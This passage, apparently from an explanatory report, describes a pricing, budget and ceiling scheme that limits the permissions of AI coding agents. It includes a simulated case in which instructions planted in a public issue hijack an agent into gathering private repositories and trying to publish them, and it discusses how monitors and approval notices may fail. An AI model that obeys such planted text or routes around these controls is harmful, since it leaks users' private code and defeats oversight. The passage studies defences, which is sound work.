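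The ceiling applies to every permission the agent has held since the session began. An agent that has read private code may still have it in memory after losing access, so giving the permission back doesn't make it safe to open a public channel.

The agent can lease permissions that are beyond its baseline but within its envelope. Each permission has a weight based on its power. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which includes changing permissions. In their example, the longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight, so an agent can have read access for an hour and write access for 20 minutes. It can also return a permission early.

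Borrowed permissions cost the agent units from a budget for every minute it holds them:

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Here w is the weight of each borrowed permission, h is a surcharge for repeated requests, and s is a multiplier that rises as the session approaches the ceiling. If φ is the share of a forbidden combination that is already present, s = 1/(1 − φ). With one of the three dangerous properties, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three, s would be infinite, but the system instead refuses that request, however much budget remains.

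The surcharge h starts at 1 and rises with each earlier request, including refused ones. In the simulation, each earlier request adds 0.25, and that amount halves every 30 minutes. If an agent asks once in the morning and once in the afternoon, h stays close to 1. If it asks every minute, h soon reaches 2 or 3, which doubles or triples the charge.

The budget in the simulation holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units per minute. The system grants a request only if the budget could cover the new total cost for ten minutes. Otherwise, the request goes to the owner, who may approve extra units for that purpose alone. If the budget runs out, the agent loses everything it has borrowed and returns to the baseline.

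Charging an agent for the access it holds, rather than for each request, means it can't save units by splitting a large request into small ones. Suppose an agent wants to read ten private code repositories and s is 3. Before the surcharge, holding access to all ten costs 30 units a minute, whether the agent asked for them in one request or ten. The surcharge makes the ten separate requests more expensive.

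Permissions can also use more units together than they would separately. Reading code uses 1.5 units a minute when untrusted text is the only dangerous property in the session. If the agent then borrows a channel for making public changes, s rises to 3 and the same read access uses twice as many units. An agent can still save units by borrowing permissions only when it needs them, but the saving comes from holding less authority.

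The budget caps exposure even if the agent ignores every price. Over an hour, the simulated agent can spend at most 600 units plus 300 from refilling, unless the owner adds more. When s is 3, that is enough to hold read access to five extra repositories for the full hour. The cap holds only if every route by which the agent can act goes through the system, which is the hardest condition to meet. A password stored inside one of the agent's tools, for example, would give it authority that the system doesn't charge for. The system must also label data and channels correctly and withdraw access promptly.

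The idea of pricing access is older than AI agents. In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed tokens for access to secret documents. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on screen for a day. Designers of later schemes worried that constant decisions about price would burden staff. Software can compare prices without tiring, but it has no natural reason to save its budget.

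### An honest repair and a hijacked summary

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the design with a simulated coding agent whose user has two public repositories to work on and 48 private ones. Its baseline lets it read issues, which are public comments about problems in the code. Strangers can write these, so every session begins with one dangerous property, exposure to untrusted text.

In the first case, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. At minute 40, the agent borrows read access to the code, which uses 1.5 units a minute. At minute 46, having found the fault, it asks for write access. Writing to a public repository opens an outside channel, so s rises to 3. With a small increase for the second request, holding both permissions uses about 14 units a minute. The agent finishes at minute 52 and returns both. It has used 9 units (6 × 1.5) on the diagnosis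 and about 84 (6 × 14) on the repair, or about 93 in total.

Borrowing both permissions at the start for 20 minutes would have used 240 units. Borrowing both at minute 40 and returning them at minute 52 would have used 144 units, so about two-thirds of the saving comes from the early return and one-third from asking in two steps. In this system, an honest agent that wants to save units has a reason to escalate its requests.

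In the second case, the agent has to summarise the issues in the other public repository, one of which contains planted instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. From minute 92, the agent asks to read a different private repository each minute. The session now combines untrusted text with sensitive data, so s is 3, and the surcharge rises from 1.16 on the first repository to 2.97 on the eighth. The total cost rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute.

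At minute 96, the agent also asks to propose a change to the public repository, which would give it a way to publish the code. The system refuses because this would complete the forbidden combination. At minute 100, the budget cannot support a ninth private repository, so the system sends the request to the owner. It adds the next 21 requests to the same notice, so the owner gets one question about all 22 repositories. Just after minute 110, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to the eight private repositories it already had. At minute 125, the agent asks again to propose a public change, and the system refuses because the session has already handled private code.

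The four measures give quite different pictures of these cases:

| Measure | Honest repair | Hijacked summary |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Read access, then write access | 30 equal requests to read, and two for a public channel |
| Number of requests | 2 | 32 |
| Fit with the task | Both needed | None needed |
| Highest cost of authority held | About 14 units a minute | 49.3 units a minute |

A rule that checked only for growth would flag the repair at its second request. It would not flag the hijacked agent during the first four minutes, and after that it would flag only the attempt to open a public channel. The other three measures all correctly identify the hijacked agent.

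The three methods would respond at different times. A reviewer who knew the task could object to the first private repository at minute 92. The cumulative-sum rule from the earlier example, starting from zero, would raise an alarm at minute 94, after three off-task requests. The budget brought in the owner only at minute 100. But the budget doesn't require anyone to judge whether a request fits the task, which Noyan's software often got wrong.

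The ceiling mattered most because it kept the private code from being published. The budget limited how much code the agent could reach in the meantime, and the surcharge lowered that limit from 13 private repositories at once to eight. None of these controls can undo a disclosure, which can take seconds, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend that authority whose misuse is irreversible should require approval for each use or be placed beyond the ceiling.

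The two cases show how the rules fit together, but they don't test how well the rules would work. Parkinson and colleagues scripted both agents and chose the parameters to make the behaviour visible, and they warn against treating the simulation as an empirical result. Nobody has tested the design in deployment.

### What to show an owner

A notice to the owner is useful only if it leads to a better decision than the usual prompt, which people nearly always approve. Parkinson and colleagues propose that the system build the notice from its own records of the task, the permissions requested, and what the session has already been exposed to, so that the notice doesn't depend on the agent's account.

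For the hijacked summary, such a notice could show that the user asked for a summary of public issues, and that the agent has asked to read 22 private repositories, already has access to eight, and has read text written by strangers. Most owners would probably notice the mismatch between the first two facts, but they would be much less likely to notice it in 22 separate prompts that each named one repository.

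Anthropic's automated check follows the same principle. It compares the user's messages with the agent's actions, but doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve something dangerous. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool results, the check became worse at recognising actions that went too far. When the check received only the agent's actions, it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Codex's reviewer, by contrast, also receives the agent's visible updates and tool results.

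An owner may still need the agent's reason for a request. The programmer in the opening example had no other way to learn that the test depended on a database. The notice could show the agent's reason separately, below the facts the system has recorded, and label it as a claim to check.

When the framework by Ji and colleagues cannot determine whether to allow an action, it shows the user the path that information has taken through the system and a short description of the risk. The user can refuse the action (the default), allow it once, or always allow that pattern. The last option spares the user repeated questions but creates a permanent exception, and an agent's authority can build up unnoticed through a series of these exceptions. Permission that expires automatically would be safer because nobody would have to remember to revoke it.

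Parkinson and colleagues suggest periodically reviewing the permissions that an agent needs repeatedly. The system would propose adding a permission to the baseline if the agent had borrowed it in a large share of recent tasks, and removing one that the agent no longer used, but the owner would decide. At the small firm, the manager approved the bill-paying agent's four permissions one month at a time and never saw them together. Such a review could list all four at once.

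Researchers have not yet tested whether such notices work. Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing batched, explained requests with ordinary prompts and measuring how often owners approve malicious requests and how long they take to decide.

### The cost to legitimate work

An honest agent can make the same requests as the hijacked one. Suppose the user asks for a list of outdated software in 30 private repositories. The agent asks to read them one after another, and under the simulated rules it runs short of budget after about eight. It has made as many requests and holds as much authority as the agent in the attack. The only difference is that its requests fit the task. The owner can resolve this with one approval, but the job stalls if the owner is asleep or in a meeting. In the simulation, a request for approval expires after 30 minutes.

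The ceiling also blocks some useful jobs. A company that wants to publish part of its private code needs an agent to read it and then write to a public repository, in a session that has probably included untrusted text. Parkinson and colleagues would require either the owner's approval for that use or a trusted process that cleans the code and passes it to a separate session. Starting a new session isn't enough if the agent has to read the private code again.

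An attack can also delay the honest work that follows it, because an exhausted budget takes two hours to refill completely. If the next task were a repair like the first, the agent would have to wait at least 28 minutes before it could borrow write access without the owner's help. The surcharge from the hijacked session's requests would make the wait longer.

Noyan's forbidden pairs of permissions can block legitimate work if the software checks them too early. With the language model switched off, the software applied the rules to every permission a department was allowed to hold, and blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't use both permissions in the forbidden pair. Checking the pairs only when an agent tries to use the second permission should avoid nearly all of these refusals, but Noyan has not tested this.

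Du and colleagues set RATION's limits on usual counts so that each of the three counts interrupts about 5% of harmless runs. Between 5% and 15% of harmless runs would therefore trigger at least one interruption. An interruption only prompts the agent to think again, which takes little effort. If every interruption went to a person instead, the owner of a busy agent might soon approve them without reading them.

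Showing agents the price of each permission might reduce these drawbacks by leading them to ask for less. But an agent could also ignore the prices, or save units by leaving the job half done. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving agents the same tasks under four conditions: no price information, an instruction to prefer low privilege, visible prices without a budget, and visible prices with an enforced budget. If visible prices alone led agents to hold less authority and still finish their tasks, owners could gain much of the benefit without cutting work short.
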